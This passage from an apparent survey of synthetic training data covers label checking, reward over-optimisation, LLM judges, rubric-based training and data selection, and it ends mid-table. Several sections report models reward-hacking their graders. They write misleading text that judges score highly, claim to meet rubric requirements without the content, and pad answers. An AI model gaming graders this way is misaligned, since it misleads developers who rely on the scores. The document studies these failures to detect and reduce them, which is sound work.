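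Generators sometimes work on problems that they usually get wrong even with full reasoning, especially if a developer wants hard examples. The programming experiment is closer to that case. Qwen3 1.7B reasoned freely and solved about 30% of the problems. As its own judge, it overstated its accuracy by 0.275 before any training. When it chose the program it rated highest out of 16 for each problem, the overstatement reached 0.588, and only 29% of the chosen programs passed the tests.

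### Checking by agreement

The surest check is to compare an answer with a known correct one, like the one Zhou kept hidden, but newly invented problems rarely come with one. A common substitute is to sample many solutions and treat the most frequent answer as correct. This differs from asking judges to vote on one answer, because the solvers produce their own answers instead of approving one they are shown.

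In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way from little more than a description of the task. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o used the description and related passages from sources such as Wikipedia to write questions, along with harder and easier versions of them. The most common of 16 sampled answers became each question's label. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, tried each question 64 times. The team kept 500 questions that the student solved occasionally but not reliably, and used GRPO to reward answers that matched the label.

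On GSM8K, training on synthetic examples raised the student's score from 62.5% to 91.7%, compared with 91.2% for the same training on 500 human-labelled examples. Synthetic examples worked about as well as human ones on advanced mathematics and logic, but scores were 2.5 and 2.9 points lower on two medical tests. These tests have known answers, so the student couldn't have earned its scores by writing answers that were convincing but wrong. When the student was Llama 3.2 3B in its plain pretrained form, reinforcement learning failed on both synthetic and human data, which suggests that the student caused the failure, not the labels.

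Selecting questions by difficulty probably removed some wrong labels too. If the student never produces the labelled answer in 64 attempts, the label may well be wrong, and the method ranks such questions last. But the method would not remove a wrong label that matches a mistake the student sometimes makes. The question would look hard but solvable, and training would reward the mistake.

Voting cancels random errors, but not errors that the solvers share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer on multiple-choice questions than on open numerical ones, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose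 from. The same applies when a judge answers the question itself before grading.

The problem grows when a model repeatedly trains on its own votes. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), people checked the labels a model had produced by voting on machine-written questions. With unrestricted question writing, 83% of the labels were correct after the first round of training and 65% after the fifth. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, but a version that kept a record of past errors scored 72% on the same fifth-round questions, so the training also mattered. *AERO* (2026) reports that label accuracy fell to 35% by the last of five rounds, but it judged the labels against another model's answers. Guo and colleagues avoided this loop by having a separate model label the data once.

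### Checking by program and by proof

A developer can also start from something a program can compute and write the question afterwards. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) took programming-contest problems with known working solutions and had a language model rewrite them as everyday word problems. They ran each solution on new inputs to get the answers, and added commands that print intermediate values so that the written explanation had correct numbers to follow at each step. After GRPO training on this data, Qwen3 4B's average rose from 58.9 to 62.7 on general reasoning tests and from 64.2 to 69.0 on mathematics. The weak point is the rewriting, because if it changes the problem, the program's answer is wrong for the new question.

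Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, compared three sources of answers directly. Their system turns an image into a structured record, such as a table of the values in a chart. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer, and a model checks each fact the program used against the image. People checked the answers to 500 questions, with these results:

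| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Approximate number of wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with facts checked by a model | 76.0% | 94.4% | 21 |
| Majority of five sampled answers | 92.0% | 76.4% | 109 |
| Model judge choosing among the same five | 90.8% | 82.2% | 81 |

The program method kept fewer questions than the judge and about a quarter as many wrong answers. It still relies on a model to read the image, though a short claim such as "the mug is blue" is easier to check than a complete answer. The correct labels seem to have helped the student, Qwen3-VL 2B, a small model that reads images and text. It gained an average of 3.2 points across ten benchmarks, and removing the fact check reduced that gain by 1.5 points.

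Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of correctness. In languages such as Dafny, a programmer writes a specification of what the code must do, and a verifier accepts the code only if it can prove that the specification holds for every permitted input. In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) had language models write, repair and extend such programs, and collected over 100,000 that the verifier accepted. Training on this data raised Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B from 8.7% to 43.0% on a benchmark that requires adding the annotations a proof needs, the same score that Claude Opus 4.5 gets with one attempt.

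A verifier rejects a convincing but invalid proof. But the generator also writes the specification, and the verifier accepts a program that provably does something trivial as readily as a useful one. Poesia and colleagues warn that if the verifier is the only signal, the models could converge on simple programs. They therefore trained only on the third of successful examples with the rarest features, such as unusual loop structures.

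### Examples that have no such check

These methods work only when a program can compare, compute or prove the answer. All eight of Guo and colleagues' tasks end in a number, a short expression, a label or a choice between fixed options. An email, a story, an essay or career advice has no single correct answer to match, and 16 sampled versions would be 16 different texts. Forecasts have correct answers, but nobody knows them yet. A grader can check a summary or translation against the source text for invented facts or missing passages, but it can't use the source to decide which of two faithful versions is better.

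Even a mathematics example is only partly checkable. Its output usually includes an explanation as well as a final number, and a student model trained on the example learns from both. A matching number doesn't prove that the explanation is sound. Printing a program's intermediate values, as in *The Imitation Game*, verifies more of the explanation, but only for problems that a program can solve.

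Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric before reading an open-ended answer, but has not tested this. The rubric would keep the judge from adjusting its standards to fit a persuasive answer. The judge would still have to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and could accept a convincing falsehood.

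## What happens when a model is trained hard against a grader?

Zhou's experiment showed that training against a judge can make wrong answers more convincing without making more answers correct. Other researchers have trained for longer and tracked both a proxy score, which training raises, and a gold score, which comes from a more trusted grader not used in training. Usually both scores rise at first, and then the gold score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

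### The over-optimisation curve

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

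Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one.

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The constant α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors wear that gain away. The peak is where the derivative is zero:

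Best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β)

Reinforcement learning: α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they give curves of the right general shape.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
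| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 225 | 15 | out of reach | 0.88 |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the gold score peaks at about n = 147. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers brings the KL divergence to 9 but gives a gold score no better than choosing the best of six, because the extra search mostly finds answers that the proxy scores too highly.

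The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it, so the same KL value represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Increasing the optimised model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation worse, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

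The fall in gold score also shows that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law can't be the only cause, because with normally distributed errors it would shrink the gain but never reverse it. There must be another cause, such as a proxy that fails on unfamiliar kinds of text.

DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

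### Early stopping, KL penalties and more data

A developer can remedy this by stopping at the peak, but needs a second measurement to find it because the proxy score does not show where it is.

A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty made the model settle earlier, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

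The amount of optimisation that a proxy can take also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K is larger than about ln M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 (ln 10), and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by about 41%.

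### Twelve hundred steps against an LLM judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, and it scored answers from 0 to 9. The team used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, which they learned to do by training on the gold judge's reasoning and then with GRPO.

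The team used these judges to train three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most of them earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

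Two countermeasures also failed. The team trained Llama against the 14B judge with KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the model hacked the judge each time. They then gave the 14B judge a rubric for every prompt, written by the gold judge, both while it learned to grade and while it supplied rewards. The rubrics made the judge more accurate, but Llama still hacked it.

The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and how the gold score had changed by the end of training.

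| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was hacked, and two judges with nearly equal agreement (86.0 and 85.9) led to opposite results. After a thousand steps, the judge grades answers very different from those used to measure agreement.

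The rising gold scores did not mean that the answers had improved. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers by a Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it earned its scores with text that misled the judges instead of doing what the user had asked. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared this model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave it a score of 89.6%. That put the 8-billion-parameter model slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

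Only some reasoning judges led to this result. Models hacked the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, in the ordinary way, and did the same with judges that reasoned only briefly. The two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and the Llama model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. But a second Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, again by writing misleading text.

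### When the gold judge is wrong too

Researchers often use a stronger grader to detect hacking, but these results limit what this check can show. A fall in the stronger grader's score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise could mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned to exploit a weakness both graders share.

The training judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses, so some overlap in their errors is unsurprising. But the same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, comes from an earlier generation of models, used a different prompt and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The gold judge missed the pattern even though its prompt already included a warning about text written to win a high score, and it still missed it after the team rewrote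 the prompt to describe the pattern.

People noticed the problem as soon as they read the answers. There was also a hint in the gold scores, which rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden jump late in training is a good reason to read a sample of outputs before trusting the score.

### Rubric criteria that a judge credits by mistake

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, so researchers can see which ones a model learns to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a training judge marked as met. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics to provide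 the gold standard.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three gold judges rejected. The table compares this share with the judge's errors before training.

| Training judge | Subject | Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion, before training | New credits that all gold judges rejected, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
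| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39% rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rejected credits are probably noise, because a verdict that flips at random also counts as a new credit. The rise during training is better evidence of hacking. By the end, about two-thirds of what the weak judge newly rewarded in medicine was wrong, compared with only a tenth of its verdicts that were wrong in this way at the start. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

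The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error, which were almost equally common:

- The judge accepted part of a requirement (36.0%). If a criterion asked for a drug and its dose, for instance, the judge might accept an answer that named only the drug.
- It treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out (34.6%).
- It accepted text on the right topic that did not make the specific point (29.4%).

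The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

The model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also depended on the quality of the judge. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still rising.

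Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to find the stopping point without a gold judge. At each check, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, this signal followed the gold score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the gold score's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop. The team trained only one model for each combination, so the signal's reliability across repeated runs is unknown.

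### Biases planted on purpose

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known fault to the reward, because observing a hacked model does not show which of the judge's faults caused the damage. Their reward was an ordinary judge's rubric score plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3 4B with four such biases on each of two datasets.

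The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, after anywhere from 68 to 478 steps. The other two runs may only have needed more time. The model found a bias sooner when answers with the rewarded feature also tended to be good early in training, because rewarding good answers then reinforced the feature too. A plausible bias, such as one toward detailed answers, may therefore be more dangerous than an absurd one.

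Exploiting a planted bias toward self-praise reduced the model's ability. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On instruction-following data, the same bias lowered the score on the matching benchmark from 33.3 to 23.7. But the model's score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an LLM judge, was two points higher than without the bias, so a developer who checked only that kind of benchmark would have missed the decline.

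### What a rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three gold judges compare the original model with the medical model trained against the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

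The judges also rated the answers on five qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. After training, the answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on errors it should avoid. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind it met fell slightly. This is a correlation, and changing the rubric weights would test whether they caused the effect. The judgments without rubrics also come from language models, which may favor different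 answer lengths than a patient would.

The stopping signal would not have detected this problem. In the runs with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, including the rubric's omissions.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair rubrics before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but then placing it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

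The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Repairing them did not make them much longer. The team then trained three models using rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the gains were often small. Qwen 2.5 7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.6% with repaired rubrics, 32.4% with the next best and 28.9% before training.

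It is less clear whether the repairs prevent hacking. The team did not track a gold score during training, and the final grader was GPT-4.1, which the Llama outputs had misled on Arena-Hard. As indirect evidence, they cite the gains that remain after correcting for length and formatting. Repairing a rubric's text also doesn't stop a judge from misapplying it. An attacker that writes a few faulty answers searches much less thoroughly than a model that trains for hundreds of steps.

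### Saturated scores and Rubric Dropout

When a model is trained hard against a grader, its score from that grader can keep rising after its score from a separate judge starts to fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Late in training, the 8B model earned 98.0% of the available reward on medical prompts like those it had trained on. On new prompts from a harder benchmark, the training judge's score rose to 72%, but the score from the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44.

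Even when the average score is nearly perfect, small differences between answers can produce large updates, because GRPO rescales the differences within each group. Suppose 15 of 16 answers to a prompt get full marks and the other misses one criterion. The 15 answers then each get an advantage of about +0.26 and the other gets −3.87, whether the criterion was worth half the marks or one-twentieth. If all 16 get full marks, the prompt provides no training signal. Late in training, a few remaining criteria therefore determine most of the updates, and a judge's error on one of them can have a large effect.

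Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On science prompts, every late answer reached the length limit, so some of the drop in gold score may come from answers being cut off.

Rubric Dropout removes randomly selected criteria from the reward at each step, so no single criterion counts every time. It scores all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The table shows gold scores with and without dropout of about half the criteria. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

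| Model and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Best score, dropout | Late score, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

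Dropout improved the late scores in five of six cases, by up to 7 points, but much of the decline remained. With the 8B science model, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In every row, stopping at the peak without dropout gave a better model than continuing to train with dropout. However, early stopping requires the developer to pay for a gold judge at regular intervals, and this one cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The peak scores are also slightly inflated because the team used the same prompts to select the peaks and to measure them.

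Dropout helps only partly, probably because it doesn't change the average direction of training before GRPO's rescaling. Each criterion stays in the reward with probability 1 − f, so every criterion's average contribution shrinks by the same factor. Dropout only adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This should slow the learning of narrow tricks, but it can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks or correct a judge that misreads one.

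Dropping related criteria together improved the gold scores further. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, dropping each criterion independently with a probability of 50% removes the requirement only 25% of the time, while dropping both as a block removes it 50% of the time. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the gold scores, with a medical score late in training of 27.0 instead of 28.2.

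Yang and colleagues describe dropout as a less compute-intensive substitute for a reward-model ensemble. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by using the lowest one, so that a text earns a high reward only if every model scores it highly. This takes more compute because each model must be trained and run. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), whom Yang and colleagues cite, report in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". That fits Zhou's result with a panel of judges.

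### From answering users to writing training data

Nearly all these experiments train a model to answer users. It is reasonable to infer that their results also apply to a model that generates training data, because in both cases a grader scores the model's text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. LM-Mixup also provides some direct evidence. Its generator began reproducing memorised answers when Deng and colleagues removed one part of its reward.

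Training on synthetic data can also make later reward hacking more likely. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on answers written by a larger model with access to the rubric, then trained it further with a rubric reward. On science questions, the student increasingly wrote that it had met the requirements without supplying the required content. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such language. When the judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for claims alone, the average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

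A different first stage largely avoided this. The student wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which could again see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and stricter grading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The size of the difference depends on the grader. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same benchmark and had to quote evidence for each content criterion, the gaps were smaller, at 0.682 against 0.735 for a 3B student and 0.815 against 0.829 for a 7B one.

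Filtering usually applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. A filter that keeps a fraction q of the examples multiplies the probability of each kept example by 1/q, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q). Keeping half gives 0.7, and keeping the best tenth gives 2.3. In the invented best-of-n example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to keeping fewer than 2% of examples. With a poor grader, the gold score may peak earlier, and a filter that applies little pressure can still let through many wrong answers, as Zhou's did.

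The pressure adds up if a developer repeatedly trains the generator on the surviving examples and applies the same filter to its new output. If the generator learns to reproduce the surviving examples exactly each time, ten rounds that each keep half the examples amount to a single filter that keeps one in 1,024, with a KL divergence of 6.9.

REFINE-AF also used only 3,200 graded examples, whereas Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024. REFINE-AF showed no obvious hacking, but its training was so short that this is weak evidence that its formula would withstand longer training.

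A hacked generator could do more harm than a hacked assistant. It may write the inputs as well as the outputs, so it could also raise its score by choosing inputs that are easy to answer in the style the grader scores highly. If it uses the same template for thousands of examples, a student trained on them will probably learn that template. None of these experiments trained a student on a hacked model's outputs, so the size of that effect is unknown.

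## Does a high grade mean that an example is useful for training?

Self-Instruct's faulty but useful examples showed that an example's training value can differ from its quality as text. The direct way to find out whether a grader selects useful examples is to train student models on the examples it selects.

### Measuring training value

Let V(D) be a student's score on held-out tasks after training on dataset D, minus its score before training. The benefit of using a grader is then

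V(examples the grader selected) − V(random examples from the same pool)

with the same number of examples, the same student and suitable training settings in both runs. The random run matters because almost any reasonable data improves an untuned model. In the LM-Mixup experiments, DS2, which filters by a judge's ratings, raised the student's average by 14.8 points, but random examples raised it by 10.8. The filter therefore deserves credit for only 4.0 points.

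A grader that favours long answers complicates the comparison. The 1,000 examples it picks may contain twice as many tokens as 1,000 random ones, so one student trains on more text. Matching the number of tokens removes this advantage, but then the two students see different numbers of examples.

Experiments like these are expensive, which is one reason to use a grader. But Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) argue in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* that any measure of training data other than training a model on it may be only indirect.

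### Filters that improved students

AlpaGasus (2023), an early case for grading, used an LLM judge to select a small part of the Alpaca dataset. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that a student trained on a judge's selection can do as well as one trained on the whole dataset. According to Moon and colleagues, a 2024 study used a much simpler rule, keeping the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, and the resulting student beat both AlpaGasus and a student trained on all of Alpaca. So a student didn't need much of Alpaca, and length alone, without a judge, was enough to choose which examples to keep.

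Tests with known answers give better evidence that grading helps. DS2 gained 4.0 points on such benchmarks, but it also favours unusual examples, so the grades alone may not explain the gain. The reward-model filter in RewardDS also made its student model better at programming.

A filter can also check for one specific property. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a student model to answer from a long document instead of from memory. They changed the names and numbers in public documents and had a model write questions with rubrics. A second model then answered each question twice, once with the document and once without. A judge scored both answers, and the team kept an example only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the rubric, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the difference was at least 40 points. About a third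 of the examples failed.

To test the filter, the team trained one student on 3,000 filtered examples and another on 3,000 unfiltered ones. Both were tested on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on long documents, in which a task counts as solved only if a judge finds that the answer meets every item in the rubric. The student trained on filtered data solved 364 tasks (19.17%), and the other solved 337 (17.75%). Two independent samples of this size could easily differ by that much through chance, though testing both students on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The test may also understate the filter's effect, because about two-thirds of the unfiltered examples would have passed the filter.

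### Choosing by the student's uncertainty

A developer can look for questions that the student finds hard and generate more like them, instead of grading finished examples. Kessler and colleagues compared several ways of finding such questions. In each round, the student answered a pool of seed questions, and a selection rule picked 1,000 of them. A generator wrote a new question modelled on each one and answered it. The team then retrained the student from its original weights on all the synthetic data generated so far.

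The simplest rule picked the questions on which the student was most uncertain, measured by the average negative log probability that the student assigned to the tokens of its own answer. If the student gives each token a probability of 0.9, its uncertainty is 0.11, and if it gives each token 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.51. This rule needs neither a correct answer nor another model. The LLM judge scored both the student's answer and the generator's answer from 1 to 10 to find questions that the student answered badly.

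The team ran the experiment on four reasoning datasets, each with a different student. The table shows the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly when the team used the uncertainty rule to choose the seeds.

| Dataset | Student | Synthetic examples | Student's accuracy | Generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | Mistral 7B | 10,000 | 80.6 | 94.9 |
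| MATH, three easiest levels | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| ProntoQA (logic) | Qwen 1.5 7B | 8,000 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6,000 | 85.0 | 22.6 |

The student could outperform its generator at the Game of 24 because the generator made new puzzles by working backwards from solved ones, and a program checked them.

Random selection needed between 1.3 and 2 times as much data to match the best rule on each dataset. Selecting by uncertainty did about as well as selecting by the judge's grades, or better. It also had the best overall record across datasets and amounts of data when Kessler and colleagues counted one method as beating another only if the gap exceeded their combined standard errors. They show its lead over the judge in charts but do not state it in points. Selecting by a reward model's scores did worse than random selection on the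 Game of 24, which they attribute to the model favoring long answers.

The judge was also far more expensive, because the large model had to answer each question itself and then read both answers. The team concludes that this money is better spent on generating more examples.

These results don't count against using a judge to remove bad examples, because the judge graded the student's attempts and not the finished training data. Such a filter would also have had little to remove, since the generator was usually right on three of the datasets and a program checked the fourth. With a weaker generator, selecting hard questions would probably bring in more wrong answers, and a correctness check would matter more.

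### Answer length compared with prompt length

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested whether simple measurements of an example predict its training value. They used four:

- the total length of the example
- the response ratio, which is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt
- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words
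- alignment, which is how close the prompt and response are in meaning according to a small language model

For each metric, they sorted the examples by score and cut the list into three bins with about the same number of tokens, rather than examples, so that a bin with longer examples would not provide far more training. They then fine-tuned a separate student on each bin. With two base models (Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two instruction datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this took 48 training runs. The main outcome was perplexity on held-out answers, which is lower when the student assigns those answers higher probability.

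The response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Examples with a high ratio gave lower perplexity with both models and on both datasets, while examples with high alignment did so only on Natural Instructions. On FLAN, examples in the middle alignment bin did best.

The team suspected that alignment mostly looked useful when it coincided with a high response ratio. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the top alignment bin, while on FLAN 49.2% were in the middle one. To test this, they removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN, sorted the rest by alignment again and trained new students, and the middle bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the high-alignment examples and sorted by response ratio, the results hardly changed. This is good evidence that the response ratio explains more than alignment does.

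The response ratio may reflect the amount of training a student gets more than the quality of the examples. The student learns mainly from predicting the response, but the size of each bin counts prompt and response tokens together. In a bin of a million tokens, a response-to-prompt ratio of 1 gives 500,000 response tokens, while a ratio of 0.05 gives about 48,000. Having more response tokens per bin is still an advantage for a developer with a fixed computing budget. But a generator rewarded for this ratio could raise it by padding its answers, and a filter based on it would discard short correct answers.

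Each run used a single random seed and a tenth of the training data. Some differences may therefore be noise, and the ranking might change with longer training. An LLM judge also scored the students' answers, but the ranges for the bins overlapped heavily. None of the four metrics was a judge's or reward model's score, so the study doesn't show whether the response ratio predicts training value better than a grader does. The effect of length also varies across studies, and longer outputs predicted a higher loss in the first version of *Instruction Mining*.

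### How training settings can reverse the verdict

Even a direct comparison of two students can lead to the wrong conclusion about their data. Moon and colleagues compared the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples with LIMA, 1,000 examples that people selected for quality and variety. They trained Llama 2 7B on each dataset with 16 combinations of settings, using two options each for the learning rate, learning rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then compared the students' answers on three sets of test prompts.

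They name five combinations that would suggest the Alpaca data is better and two that would suggest the opposite. The settings could matter more than the choice of data. In one comparison of two students trained on the same LIMA examples with different settings, one had 146 wins, 27 losses and 7 ties.

The best combination used 15 passes through the data, but most earlier studies that trained this model on 1,000 examples had used three. Those studies probably undertrained their student models, so they may have measured which dataset leads to faster learning early in training. Moon and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each dataset and comparing the best results. When they did this, the Alpaca data produced better results, as the original study had found.

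Kessler and colleagues tuned their settings once for seed data and once for synthetic data, but not for each selection rule. Wu and colleagues trained both students in their filter test with the same recipe, and a different recipe could change the 1.4-point difference between them.

### When a stronger model writes worse training data

Wu and colleagues tested whether better answers always make better training data, in which case the strongest available model would be the best one to write them. They had three models answer the same questions about documents, then trained the same student model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on each set of answers. The table gives the student's CL-bench scores in per cent. Before training, it scored 13.7.

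| Model that wrote the answers | Its own score | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reinforcement learning |
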